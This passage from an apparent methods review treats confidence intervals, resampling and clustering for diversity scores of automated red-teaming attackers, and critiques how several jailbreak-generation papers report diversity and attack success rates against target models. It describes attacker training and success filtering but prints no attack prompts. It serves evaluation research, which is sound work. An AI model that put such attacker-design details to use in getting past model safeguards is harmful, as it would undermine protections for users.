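*A truncation model for estimating Species Richness* (2017) found in simulations that the bootstrap adequately estimated the variability of a species estimate but not its location. This suggests keeping the interval's width but moving the interval. The basic bootstrap interval does this by reflecting the percentile interval around the estimate. Its lower end is twice the estimate minus the upper percentile, and its upper end is twice the estimate minus the lower percentile. For the Ukrainian data, this gives an interval of 1.210 to 1.300.

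The reflection assumes that resamples differ from the estimate in the same way as the estimate differs from the truth. At order 2, that assumption holds almost exactly for the inverse of the score. Resampling raised the inverse from 0.0595 to 0.0689, and subtracting that rise from 0.0595 gives 0.0501, or a score of 19.96. The same correction applied to the scores themselves gives only 19.1, so it is better to correct the inverse first and then take the reciprocal.

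*Comparison of the h-index for Different Fields of Research Using Bootstrap Methodology* (2017) also uses the bias-corrected accelerated (BCa) interval, a common default in statistical software. BCa takes different percentiles of the same resampled scores, depending on how many fall below the estimate. The interval can't extend above the highest resampled score, so with the 100 equally similar prompts it could never reach 20. BCa is therefore a poor choice when the bias is large.

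In *New confidence interval methods for Shannon index*, Palma, Zocchi and colleagues (2022) compared several intervals for the Shannon index (the logarithm of the order-1 Hill number) on 1,000 simulated samples from each of several communities. The bootstrap-t interval did best, and they recommend it for communities like the ones they simulated. It divides each resample's deviation from the estimate by that resample's own standard error and, like the basic interval, reflects the result around the estimate.

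None of these corrections can recover types that leave no trace in the sample. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) uses resampling to correct the downward bias of entropy, but the corrected estimates still tend to be too low when the true entropy is low. Rare types make this underestimation much worse. The earlier generator with a million rare types has a true order-1 value of 43.8 but scores 17.3 at n = 1,000, and a bootstrap correction would raise that only to about 18.4.

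### Subsampling without replacement

The bootstrap duplicates prompts only because it draws with replacement. An analyst can instead draw m prompts without replacement from the n in the sample, with m smaller than n. *Big Meaning* (Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong, 2025) uses this method to count the distinct themes that readers found in news articles, because drawing with replacement biased the counts downward.

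Subsamples need rescaling, because a subsample shares its prompts with the full set. For an average with variance σ² per prompt, subsample averages vary around the full-set average with variance σ²(n − m)/(mn), whereas the variance that matters is σ²/n. Multiplying the spread by √(m/(n − m)) converts one into the other. Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, build this into the interval

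$$\hat\theta_n\pm t_B\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}\;S,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat\theta_{m,b}-\hat\theta_n)^2}.$$

Here θ̂<sub>n</sub> is the estimate from the full set, the θ̂<sub>m,b</sub> are the estimates from B subsamples, and t<sub>B</sub> is the usual multiplier from the t-distribution with B degrees of freedom (2.06 for B = 25). With half-samples, the square root is 1, so no rescaling is needed. In simulations with 25 subsamples, the 95% intervals covered the true value 92% to 94% of the time at n = 250 and 94% to 95% at n = 1,000.

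Ohlendorff and colleagues assume independent data, a ratio m/n that stays below some limit under 1, and an estimator whose error in large samples behaves like an average of one term per item. Mean distance usually meets the last condition, as does U, the average squared similarity between different prompts, whose reciprocal is the corrected order-2 score. A count of types does not meet it, because the count depends on types so rare that they barely appear in the sample.

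The logarithm of the order-1 Vendi score is lower on average in a subsample than in the full set, and S would include that drop as if it were random scatter. Measuring the spread around the subsamples' own mean avoids this. The resulting interval is for the expected log score at n, not for the population value.

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a typical set of 100 prompts drawn from 20 equally common types. The set's uncorrected order-2 score is 16.8, and the population value is 20.

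| Method | Order-2 score |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 12.5 to 17 |
| Basic bootstrap, on the inverse score | 16.5 to 25.5 |
| Half-samples, on U | 16.5 to 25 |
| Middle 95% of corrected scores from new sets of 100 | 17.5 to 22.5 |

The two corrected intervals are centered correctly but wider than necessary because the types are equally common. In this case, the part of the error made up of one contribution from each prompt vanishes, and both methods overstate the remaining error by a factor of about 1.7.

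### Spread across subsamples is not uncertainty about the method

Rarefaction also draws subsamples, and readers can easily mistake their raw spread for a confidence interval. Chao and colleagues distinguish the conditional variance, which measures variation across repeated subsamples of the same set, from the unconditional variance, which measures variation across new samples from the same source. The conditional variance falls to zero as the subsample size m approaches the full sample size n. Comparisons between attackers need the unconditional variance.

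With n = 200 and m = 190, the unscaled spread of an average is only 23% of its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). The unscaled spread can also overstate the standard error. When S-GFN's 976 successes are rarefied to 79, the spread among single subsamples is more than three times the standard error of their average, because the average draws on all 976 prompts. Jailbreak-R1 has exactly 79 successes, so its spread is zero. Error bars made this way would wrongly suggest that the smaller sample gives the more certain estimate.

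If the attacker is still available, the simplest approach is to generate several new sets of size n and score each one, as Farnia and colleagues did in their simulations. The resulting interval is for the expected score at that n, not for the population value.

### Resampling with unseen types

Chao and colleagues designed a bootstrap for Hill numbers that draws from an estimated population instead of the sample. It has four steps:

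1. Estimate the sample coverage, and estimate the number of unseen types with Chao1.
2. Shrink the shares of the observed types, the rarest ones most, until they add up to the coverage.
3. Divide the remaining share equally among the unseen types.
4. Draw n prompts from this population many times, compute the measure each time, and use the standard deviation of the results to put a symmetric interval around the original estimate.

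The method works well for Generator B. Its 200 prompts have about 82 singletons and 8 doubletons, which gives an estimated coverage of 0.59 and about 410 unseen types, each with a share of 0.001. These estimates are almost exactly right. New draws from the estimated population contain about 87 types, close to the 92 observed, compared with 61 for the ordinary bootstrap.

Step 3 is the main weakness because a sample gives little information about how common the unseen types are, as *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* warns. Jailbreak-R1's successes have a coverage of 0.026, so about 97% of every simulated sample would consist of invented types, and the interval would reflect the assumptions much more than the data.

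Other versions of the bootstrap make different assumptions. *Species Abundance Distribution and Species Accumulation Curve* (2020) draws samples from a fitted statistical model, while *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint* (2014) assumes only that the distribution of counts is convex and reflects the resulting interval. All three methods need labelled types. An unseen type has no embedding, so an analyst would have to invent its similarities to the others to add it to a similarity matrix. Subsampling is therefore more practical for the Vendi score.

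### Mean distance

A bootstrap for mean distance should resample prompts and leave out any pair made of two copies of the same prompt. Keeping these pairs multiplies the resampled mean by (n − 1)/n on average, the same factor as for self-pairs.

Resampling the distances is a worse mistake. A set of 100 prompts has 4,950 distances, but each prompt contributes to 99 of them. If two distances that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is about 4.5 times the estimate that treats all 4,950 as independent.

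There is also a formula that needs no resampling. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the average distance from prompt i to all the others. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)\approx\frac{2\,\mathrm{sd}(a_i)}{\sqrt n},$$

where the 2 arises because each distance depends on two prompts. The same formula works for U with squared similarities in place of distances. For example, if U = 0.05, n = 100 and the standard deviation of the a<sub>i</sub> is 0.02, the standard error is 0.004. The interval for U is 0.042 to 0.058, and taking reciprocals gives an order-2 score between 17.3 and 23.7.

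This kind of interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent items approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that such intervals suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but fail for small, specialised ones. An interval from 79 prompts is therefore only approximate.

### Resampling whole requests, seeds and runs

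All of these methods assume independent draws, but attacks that share a target request, seed prompt or training run tend to be alike. Model evaluations have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, and on another it was only 10% larger. Miller notes that an ordinary bootstrap also fails when the questions are related.

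According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With eight attacks on each of 26 requests, as in Tava's experiment, a correlation of 0.3 would multiply the variance by 3.1. The 208 attacks would then be equivalent to about 67 independent ones.

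The remedy is to resample whole clusters. *Reconstruction* resamples whole papers, each with all five ideas generated from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, also resamples clusters, never single rows. In one case it had kept only an overall rate for 670 outputs from 52 prompts, so it calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations. That makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as it would be if all 670 outputs were counted as separate observations.

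The choice of cluster depends on the claim. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the researchers drew independently. For a claim about one trained attacker, that unit may be the harmful request or the seed prompt. For a claim about the training method, it is the training run, since a new run could converge on different attacks.

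Drawing whole seeds with replacement would duplicate every prompt from some seeds, so for diversity it is better to subsample seeds without replacement and count seeds instead of prompts in the rescaling factor. Measures based on pairs should also use only pairs from different seeds, because pairs from the same seed are more similar and would make up a larger share of the pairs in smaller subsamples.

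### What three runs can support

Suppose three training runs produce attackers that score 18, 20 and 22 at a common n. Bootstrapping their average has 27 equally likely outcomes, and one of them, or 3.7%, consists of 18 drawn three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves in its lower tail, and the same holds for 22 in the upper tail, so the interval is 18 to 22, the range of the scores. The range of three independent runs contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time.

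A t-interval is wider to allow for the small number of runs. Here it is 15 to 25, but it assumes the scores are roughly normally distributed, which three runs can't confirm. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

Three runs per method give limited evidence of a difference, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, two of which separate the groups completely, so complete separation would occur 10% of the time if the methods were equivalent. With four runs each, it would occur 2.9% of the time. A t-test can reach significance with three runs each, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

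A paper comparing two methods with three runs each can report all six scores and state that every run favoured one method. It can also claim a difference between the particular attackers it trained, if it has enough prompts from each to support the claim. But three runs per method provide only weak evidence for predicting the next training run. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* reports the minimum and maximum where it has only two models, which is sensible with so few.

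### The difference between two methods

To compare two attackers, the analyst needs an interval for the difference at a common n:

1. Rarefy both attackers to the same n and take the log of each score, so that the difference becomes a ratio.
2. Find each standard error by a method that avoids duplicates, using whole clusters.
3. If the two samples are independent, take the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.
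4. Multiply by 1.96 for the margin of error, or by a larger t-value if there are few clusters.

When the groups are independent, an analyst can also resample each one separately and subtract the results. *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026) resamples the runs of two network-testing systems separately, keeping the original group sizes. But for diversity, the bias from duplicates doesn't cancel in the subtraction, even at equal n. Attackers with order-2 population diversities of 60 and 40 would score about 37.7 and 28.8 at n = 100, a gap of 9. Their resamples would average about 27.6 and 22.5, a gap of 5.

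Suppose attacker A scores 40 and attacker B scores 32 at n = 200, each with a standard error of 0.07 on the log scale. The separate 95% intervals overlap, running from 34.9 to 45.9 for A and from 27.9 to 36.7 for B. The log difference is 0.223 with a standard error of 0.099, so its 95% interval runs from 0.029 to 0.417. A is therefore between 3% and 52% more diverse at that n, and the difference is significant.

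Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference because it adds the two margins of error, whereas independent errors partly cancel. When two estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only if the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is significant at the 5% level. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of which websites AI search engines cite, treats many overlapping intervals as a sign that the differences can't be distinguished from noise, though some of them could be real. Chao and colleagues warn that partial overlap does not rule out a significant difference. In their spider data, the intervals for the number of species overlapped at equal sample size but separated at any sample coverage between 50% and 96%, where they judged the difference significant.

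*Transgressive hybrids as hopeful holobionts*, a study of microbes in lizards, uses 83.4% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones, because checking whether two 83.4% intervals overlap is roughly equivalent to testing for a difference at the 5% level. This works when the groups are independent and have similar standard errors. A confidence interval for the difference between the groups doesn't require similar standard errors.

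If both attackers target the same requests, the analyst should resample requests and keep both attackers' prompts for each sampled request. Some requests lead to more varied attacks than others, and this pairing removes the part of that variation that the attackers share. In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates would shrink the standard error of the difference from 0.099 to 0.07, and the confidence interval for A's lead would run from 9% to 43%.

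Comparing many methods raises the chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for clustered and paired intervals, reanalysed a public comparison of several language models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between models in neighbouring ranks were not significant.

### Encoder choice

Resampling prompts or runs leaves the encoder fixed, so none of these intervals includes the uncertainty from choosing it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the encoders gave conflicting results for standard debate, and more ideas per method would have narrowed every interval without resolving the conflict. The analyst can repeat the whole analysis with several encoders, using the same resamples each time, and report one interval per encoder. Averaging these intervals into one would treat the encoders as a random sample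 from some population, which they are not.

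## What published red-teaming papers report

In 2022, Perez and colleagues scored the same number of questions from every method they compared. Many researchers now score only the prompts that work, and because attackers succeed at very different rates, the sets they score differ in size. In 2024, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues added a diversity term to their attacker's reward in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, and Beutel and colleagues designed their own diversity measure. Both practices are reasonable, but rewarding diversity means that researchers may test an attacker on much the same quantity they trained it to increase, and designing new measures leaves fewer papers with a measure in common.

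Five papers from 2025 and 2026 measure diversity in different ways. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) counts topics among an attacker's successful prompts, and Kwon and colleagues count clusters. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) averages the distances between pairs of prompts. *PLAGUE* (2025), which covers multi-turn attacks, averages the distances between whole conversations. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the method in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), combines a word-overlap score with two distances of its own.

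| | Hu and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues | Diao and colleagues | *PLAGUE* | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Topics per policy (DBSCAN clusters) | Greedy clusters | Mean cosine distance | Mean cosine distance within each harmful goal | One minus Self-BLEU; two mean distances |
| Encoder | Qwen3 or DRAMA, given only as examples | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | MiniLMv2 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for the distances |
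| Set size | 1,000 per policy, or all if fewer | All successes from 1,024 attempts | Sets of 520 to 7,700; number of pairs not stated | Not stated | 2,000 for Self-BLEU; about 160 to 560 for the distances |
| Success filter | All five responses unsafe | Average toxicity over five responses above 0.5 | Predicted success for its own sets; varies for the others | Successes only, on goals with at least two | None for Self-BLEU; successes for the distances |
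| Deduplication | By shared word pairs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Runs | Not stated | Three | Not stated | Three | One described |
| Uncertainty | None given | Standard deviation | None given | Standard deviation | A ± figure, probably the spread across pairs |

None of these measures is a Vendi score. The five papers give no confidence intervals for differences in diversity, except that Tava reports intervals from resampled requests.

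### Topics among up to 1,000 successes

Hu and colleagues test attackers against 14 safety policies, such as those on violent crime and hate. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for each policy in the paper's definition of the method, but 20,000 in its experiments. A prompt succeeds if a judge model finds all five sampled responses unsafe. It must also be new, meaning that its similarity to every earlier success, measured by shared word pairs, is below one third. For each policy, the researchers embed 1,000 successes, or all of them if there are fewer, and count the clusters. They then average the counts over the policies.

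Taking 1,000 successes from each attacker is a single rarefying draw, and it is much fairer than scoring every success. The exception for small sets removes this advantage for weak attackers. Hu and colleagues don't state how many policies fell short of 1,000 successes, but it can't be more than the number of uncovered policies. They count a policy as covered if more than 10% of an attacker's prompts succeed on it, so at 10,000 or more prompts per policy, every covered policy has more than 1,000 successes. An uncovered policy has at most 1,000 successes at 10,000 prompts. At 20,000 it has at most 2,000 and might still fill the sample.

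| Attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 |
| No fine-tuning, asked for new topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225.3 |
| Fine-tuned on a random sample of successes | 13 | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Fine-tuned on deduplicated successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 |

The attacker fine-tuned on random successes has far more successes than the original attacker but fewer topics, 181.9 against 196.1. If small sets lower the topic count, the rule should have favored the fine-tuned attacker, which can have at most one short policy while the original can have five. Set size therefore can't explain the fine-tuned attacker's lower count, and equal sets would probably widen the gap. The 7% gap could still be due to chance in a single training run.

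The rule could have exaggerated the paper's more important result, the rise from 196.1 topics to 346.4 after fine-tuning on deduplicated successes. In the worst case, the original attacker's five uncovered policies contributed no topics, and the other nine averaged 196.1 × 14/9, or 305. If the five had matched that average with full samples, the original attacker would have scored 305, still below 346.4. Some of the rise would therefore remain unless the uncovered policies are unusually rich in topics.

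The same check is less conclusive for the attacker that was asked for new topics, which has six uncovered policies. With full samples, it could have reached 346.4 if those six policies had averaged less than a fifth as many topics as the other eight. That is possible because a policy with 40 successes can't have more than 40 topics. A list of successes per policy would settle the question.

All this assumes that the count rises with n, which DBSCAN does not guarantee. DBSCAN links prompts that lie within a distance ε of each other and treats a chain of linked prompts as one cluster. If ε is 0.3, two prompts that are 0.5 apart can belong to different clusters until the sample includes a third prompt halfway between them, and then all three form one cluster. Larger samples contain more of these linking prompts. DBSCAN also has a setting for how many neighbours a prompt needs before it can start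 a cluster, and Hu and colleagues don't give theirs. They say that a small ε tends to produce clusters of one prompt, which suggests that the minimum was one. In that case a larger sample could have more topics or fewer.

Hu and colleagues set ε to 0.3, but a reader can't reproduce the topic count from that alone. Prompts link at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 if ε is a cosine distance, but at least 0.955 if it is the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1. Hu and colleagues also name two encoders as examples without specifying which one they used for the table. They varied ε for the two fine-tuned attackers in the table, and the one trained on deduplicated successes had more topics at every value. This is good evidence for the ranking of the two attackers, but not for the size of the difference between them.

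To deduplicate the training set, the researchers repeatedly found the two successful attacks with the most similar embeddings and removed one. They then judged the trained attacker by clustering embeddings. If both steps used the same encoder, the attacker may have learned to avoid attacks with similar embeddings under that encoder, which a person might not consider similar. Repeating the count with an encoder not used in training would test this.

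Another experiment in the paper shows why the number of successes matters. In each of two rounds, Hu and colleagues trained the target to refuse earlier attacks, then attacked it again.

| Round | Success rate, no fine-tuning | Topics, no fine-tuning | Success rate, fine-tuned | Topics, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 21.1% | 196.1 | 48.4% | 321.0 |
| After one round | 17.5% | 182.3 | 42.1% | 302.3 |
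| After two rounds | 13.7% | 165.3 | 39.4% | 306.3 |

The attacker without fine-tuning uses the same model and instructions in every round, yet its topic count falls by 16%. The target may have learned to refuse whole topics, or more policies may have dropped below 1,000 successes, which left the researchers with smaller sets to cluster. Counting topics at the same number of successes in every round would distinguish between the two explanations.

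These results also conflict with a remark elsewhere in the paper. When Hu and colleagues try the original attacker on eight target models, they report only coverage and success rates because, they say, the same prompts must have the same diversity. But their diversity measure counts topics among successful prompts, and which prompts succeed varies by target.

### Clusters among whatever succeeds

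Multiplying the average success rates of Kwon and colleagues by their 1,024 attempts gives the average number of prompts behind each cluster count.

| Attacker | Average successes | Average clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 939 | 3.0 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 376 | 4.0 |
| GFN, the method that S-GFN modifies | 960 | 17.7 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 75.3 |
| S-GFN | 948 | 134.0 |

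The comparison between GFN and S-GFN is sound because the two have almost the same number of successes, Kwon and colleagues trained both on the same target, and the gap of 116 clusters is about 14 times its standard error over three trials each. Curiosity, the reward from Hong and colleagues, made little difference to the cluster count here. The averages of 3 and 4 clusters have standard deviations of 1 and 3.

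For Jailbreak-R1, the average number of clusters nearly equals the average number of successes, so the cluster count adds no information beyond the success rate. Kwon and colleagues ran the published version of this attacker without retraining it on their target, and they describe it as a baseline rather than a direct comparison.

The difference in diversity between methods also depends on which classifier is used to identify successful attacks. When Kwon and colleagues replaced theirs, S-GFN went from 134 clusters to 107 and Jailbreak-R1 from 75 to 23. S-GFN therefore went from having 1.8 times as many clusters as Jailbreak-R1 to 4.6 times as many, mainly because the new classifier classified about a third as many of Jailbreak-R1's prompts as successful.

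Clusters can't outnumber successes, so a reader can also check the cluster count against the success rate. In a test on another target, gpt-oss-20B, the paper lists 90 clusters for S-GFN and a success rate of 0.51%, which would be only five prompts. The printed rate must therefore be a fraction, meaning 51%. A discrepancy for the attacker Rainbow Teaming is harder to resolve. The main results give it a success rate of 66%, or about 677 prompts, but the comparison of clustering methods gives it 38 successes. Both list 33 clusters, which would make the attacker very repetitive if it had 677 successes but hardly repetitive if it had 38. The lower figure seems more likely, because Rainbow Teaming's success rate was only 2% to 8% in most of the paper's other tests.

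The three trials may understate how much S-GFN varies between runs. They average 134 clusters with a standard deviation of 12.8, so each trial's count must be above 115. In the comparison of clustering methods, however, S-GFN has only 107 clusters from 976 successes. Either that count comes from a fourth run or something else in the set-up changed.

Kwon and colleagues also test variety without clustering, by training the target to refuse one attacker's prompts and measuring how well it then resists the other attackers. S-GFN still succeeded 56% of the time against a target trained on Jailbreak-R1's attacks, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time against a target trained on S-GFN's. This is closer to what a developer wants to know than any cluster count. But the researchers used roughly 900 training prompts for each attacker, and duplicated prompts when an attacker had too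 few successes. Jailbreak-R1's successes must have appeared about 12 times each, so some of S-GFN's advantage may come from having about 12 times as many distinct prompts to train on. Training on 75 distinct prompts from each attacker would show how much.

### Averages over pairs

Diao and colleagues compare sets of very different sizes, but they use mean distance, which does not depend on n on average.

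| Prompt set | Prompts | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 820 | 0.29 |
| GCG | 520 | 0.47 |
| AutoDAN | 520 | 0.50 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7,700 | 0.65 |
| ReNeLLM | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| AutoRed-Medium | 6,342 | 0.80 |
| AutoRed-Hard | 820 | 0.83 |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.80 either. If the prompts' average distances to the rest of their set had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for even the smallest set would be below 0.01. So the two AutoRed sets really are more spread out under this encoder. (This assumes that the researchers averaged over all pairs or a large random sample of them.)

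A complete AutoRed prompt begins with a description of an invented speaker, such as a virus researcher or a dog owner, while several of the other methods put every request in much the same template. Some of the difference in diversity scores may therefore come from the text around the requests, and Diao and colleagues don't report a score for the requests alone.

The AutoRed paper also measures the distance between each prompt and the seed prompt it came from, and states that AutoRed scores highest on both measures. This is true only of AutoRed-Hard, since AutoRed-Medium scores 0.887 on distance from the seed, below GPTFuzzer's 0.908. Both AutoRed distance scores are hard to interpret because the method is designed to work without seed prompts, and the paper does not explain what it used in their place.

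*PLAGUE* averages distances only between successful conversations about the same harmful goal, which removes the variety that comes from the goals. This is sensible when every attacker has to pursue the same 200 goals. But a goal counts only if the attacker succeeded on it at least twice, so a weaker attacker's score comes from fewer and probably easier goals.

On the target DeepSeek-R1, the paper's own attacker succeeds on 94.5% of goals and a rival, ActorBreaker, on 32.2%. If every goal were equally hard and each attacker had three independent tries, the paper's attacker would have two or more successes on about 198 goals and ActorBreaker on about 49. ActorBreaker has the higher diversity score, but a reader can't tell how much of its lead comes from the difference in goals. Scoring both attackers only on the goals where each has at least two successes would remove that difference.

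The comparison between two versions of the paper's own attacker is sounder. Swapping in ActorBreaker's planning step raised diversity by about 15%, and *PLAGUE* describes the change in success rate as negligible, so the two versions should qualify on similar goals. But the researchers embedded entire conversations, including the target's replies, so some of the measured diversity comes from the target. With a small encoder, the later turns may not have counted.

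Deng and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts under each of nine conditions. They computed word overlap on all 2,000, so set size can't affect that comparison. Their two distance measures use only the successful prompts, which numbered between about 160 and 560. Both measures start by subtracting one embedding from another. The first subtracts the embedding of the most similar failed prompt from that of each successful one, to isolate what made the prompt succeed, and then averages the distances between the resulting vectors.

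This average depends on the number of failures, because a larger pool contains closer matches. In these data the effect should be tiny, since the pools range only from about 1,440 to 1,840 failures. It would matter more when comparing an attacker with 50 failures to one with 950.

The ± figures in the paper's results, mostly around 0.17, are too large to be standard errors of these averages and are probably the spread of the individual distances. If so, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.03. The best condition, which uses automatically generated personas of ordinary users, has an average distance of 1.11 against 0.92 for the baseline, so these two lists clearly differ. The difference between 0.96 for one of the expert personas and 0.92 for the baseline could be due to chance. These standard errors assume independent prompts, but the method creates new prompts by altering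 earlier ones. There also seems to have been only one run per condition, so the results are weak evidence of what a second run would produce.

That expert persona's prompts are clearly less varied than the baseline's by word overlap (0.51 against 0.61), but at least as varied by distance. This may be because a fixed persona repeats the same words while still changing the baseline prompts in different ways, or because the overlap score covers all the prompts and the distance score covers only the ones that worked. Computing both measures on both sets of prompts would show which explanation is right.

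### Figures from different papers

Some figures in these papers look comparable and aren't.

| Figures | What differs |
|---|---|
| 134 clusters for S-GFN (Kwon and colleagues); 182 topics for a fine-tuned attacker (Hu and colleagues) | Encoder, clustering method, success filter, deduplication; one pooled set against an average over 14 policies |
| Distance of 0.80 for AutoRed-Medium (Diao and colleagues); 0.22 for an untrained attacker (Tava) | Encoder; prompts on all subjects against prompts for the same request |
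| Distance of 0.80 for AutoRed-Medium (Diao and colleagues); 0.92 for a baseline (Deng and colleagues) | Distances between prompts against distances between differences of prompts, which can exceed 1 |
| One minus Self-BLEU of 0.61 for a baseline (Deng and colleagues); 0.36 for S-GFN (Kwon and colleagues) | Single words compared in pairs against an unstated version of Self-BLEU |

The success filters in the first row differ considerably in strictness. Both papers sample five responses to each prompt. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 80% of the time would pass Kwon and colleagues' filter about 94% of the time, because three unsafe responses are enough if the classifier scores each response near 0 or 1. The same prompt would pass Hu and colleagues' filter 33% of the time, because all five responses have to be unsafe. The two papers would therefore cluster different prompts even if they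 used the same attacker, target and judge.

The comparison across papers that comes closest to being valid is between AutoRed-Medium and Jailbreak-R1, which both score 0.80 with the same encoder and apparently the same measure. The two lists are about equally spread out, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally diverse, because the prompts were filtered differently. Diao and colleagues kept prompts that a trained model predicted would work on five of six targets, whereas Kwon and colleagues kept those that worked on one small target.

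### The same problem in attack success rates

Success rates depend on the number of attempts in the same way that a count of types depends on n. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues try 30 prompts for each of 200 harmful behaviours and count a behaviour as a success if any of the 30 works. If each prompt works with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>30</sup>, the same formula as for a type's chance of appearing among 30 prompts.

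It also compresses differences between attackers. An attacker whose prompts each work 15% of the time would succeed on 99% of behaviours, and one whose prompts each work 5% of the time would succeed on 79%, so a threefold difference per prompt shrinks to a ratio of 1.3.

Hu and colleagues show that the gap between two attack methods can depend heavily on how they are compared. In their main table, their own method succeeds on 96% of behaviours against Claude 3.5, and an older method called PAIR succeeds on 3%. When they gave both methods the same attacking model and the same number of queries, their method scored 92% and PAIR scored 28%, which narrowed the gap from 93 points to 64.

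The definition of success can also change the ranking. *PLAGUE* scores every attack in two ways. The first is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the response fulfils the harmful goal. The second gives 0 for a refusal and otherwise rates how convincing and specific the response is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack on OpenAI's o3 | Yes-or-no success rate | Average graded score |
|---|---|---|
| *PLAGUE*'s own attacker | 66.2% | 81.4% |
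| GOAT | 44.5% | 58.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| X-Teaming | 26.5% | 48.0% |
| FITD | 11.5% | 65.5% |

FITD ranks last on the first measure and second on the other. The paper's headline success rate of 81.4% is the graded score, an average quality rating rather than the share of attacks that worked. A set of attacks that all drew middling responses would score 50% without a single clear success. The choice of measure also affects diversity comparisons limited to successful prompts, because it determines which prompts are included.

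A success rate can also describe either a list of prompts or the generator that wrote them. AutoRed-Hard succeeds against GPT-4o 82% of the time, while a human-written set, StrongREJECT, succeeds 1% of the time. But Diao and colleagues had already selected AutoRed's prompts for their predicted success on six other models. In one test of the first stage, before any refinement, 42 of 100,000 generated prompts reached the score needed for the Hard set. A developer can therefore use the 82% to judge how hard the selected list is to resist, but not how often the generator writes a prompt that works.
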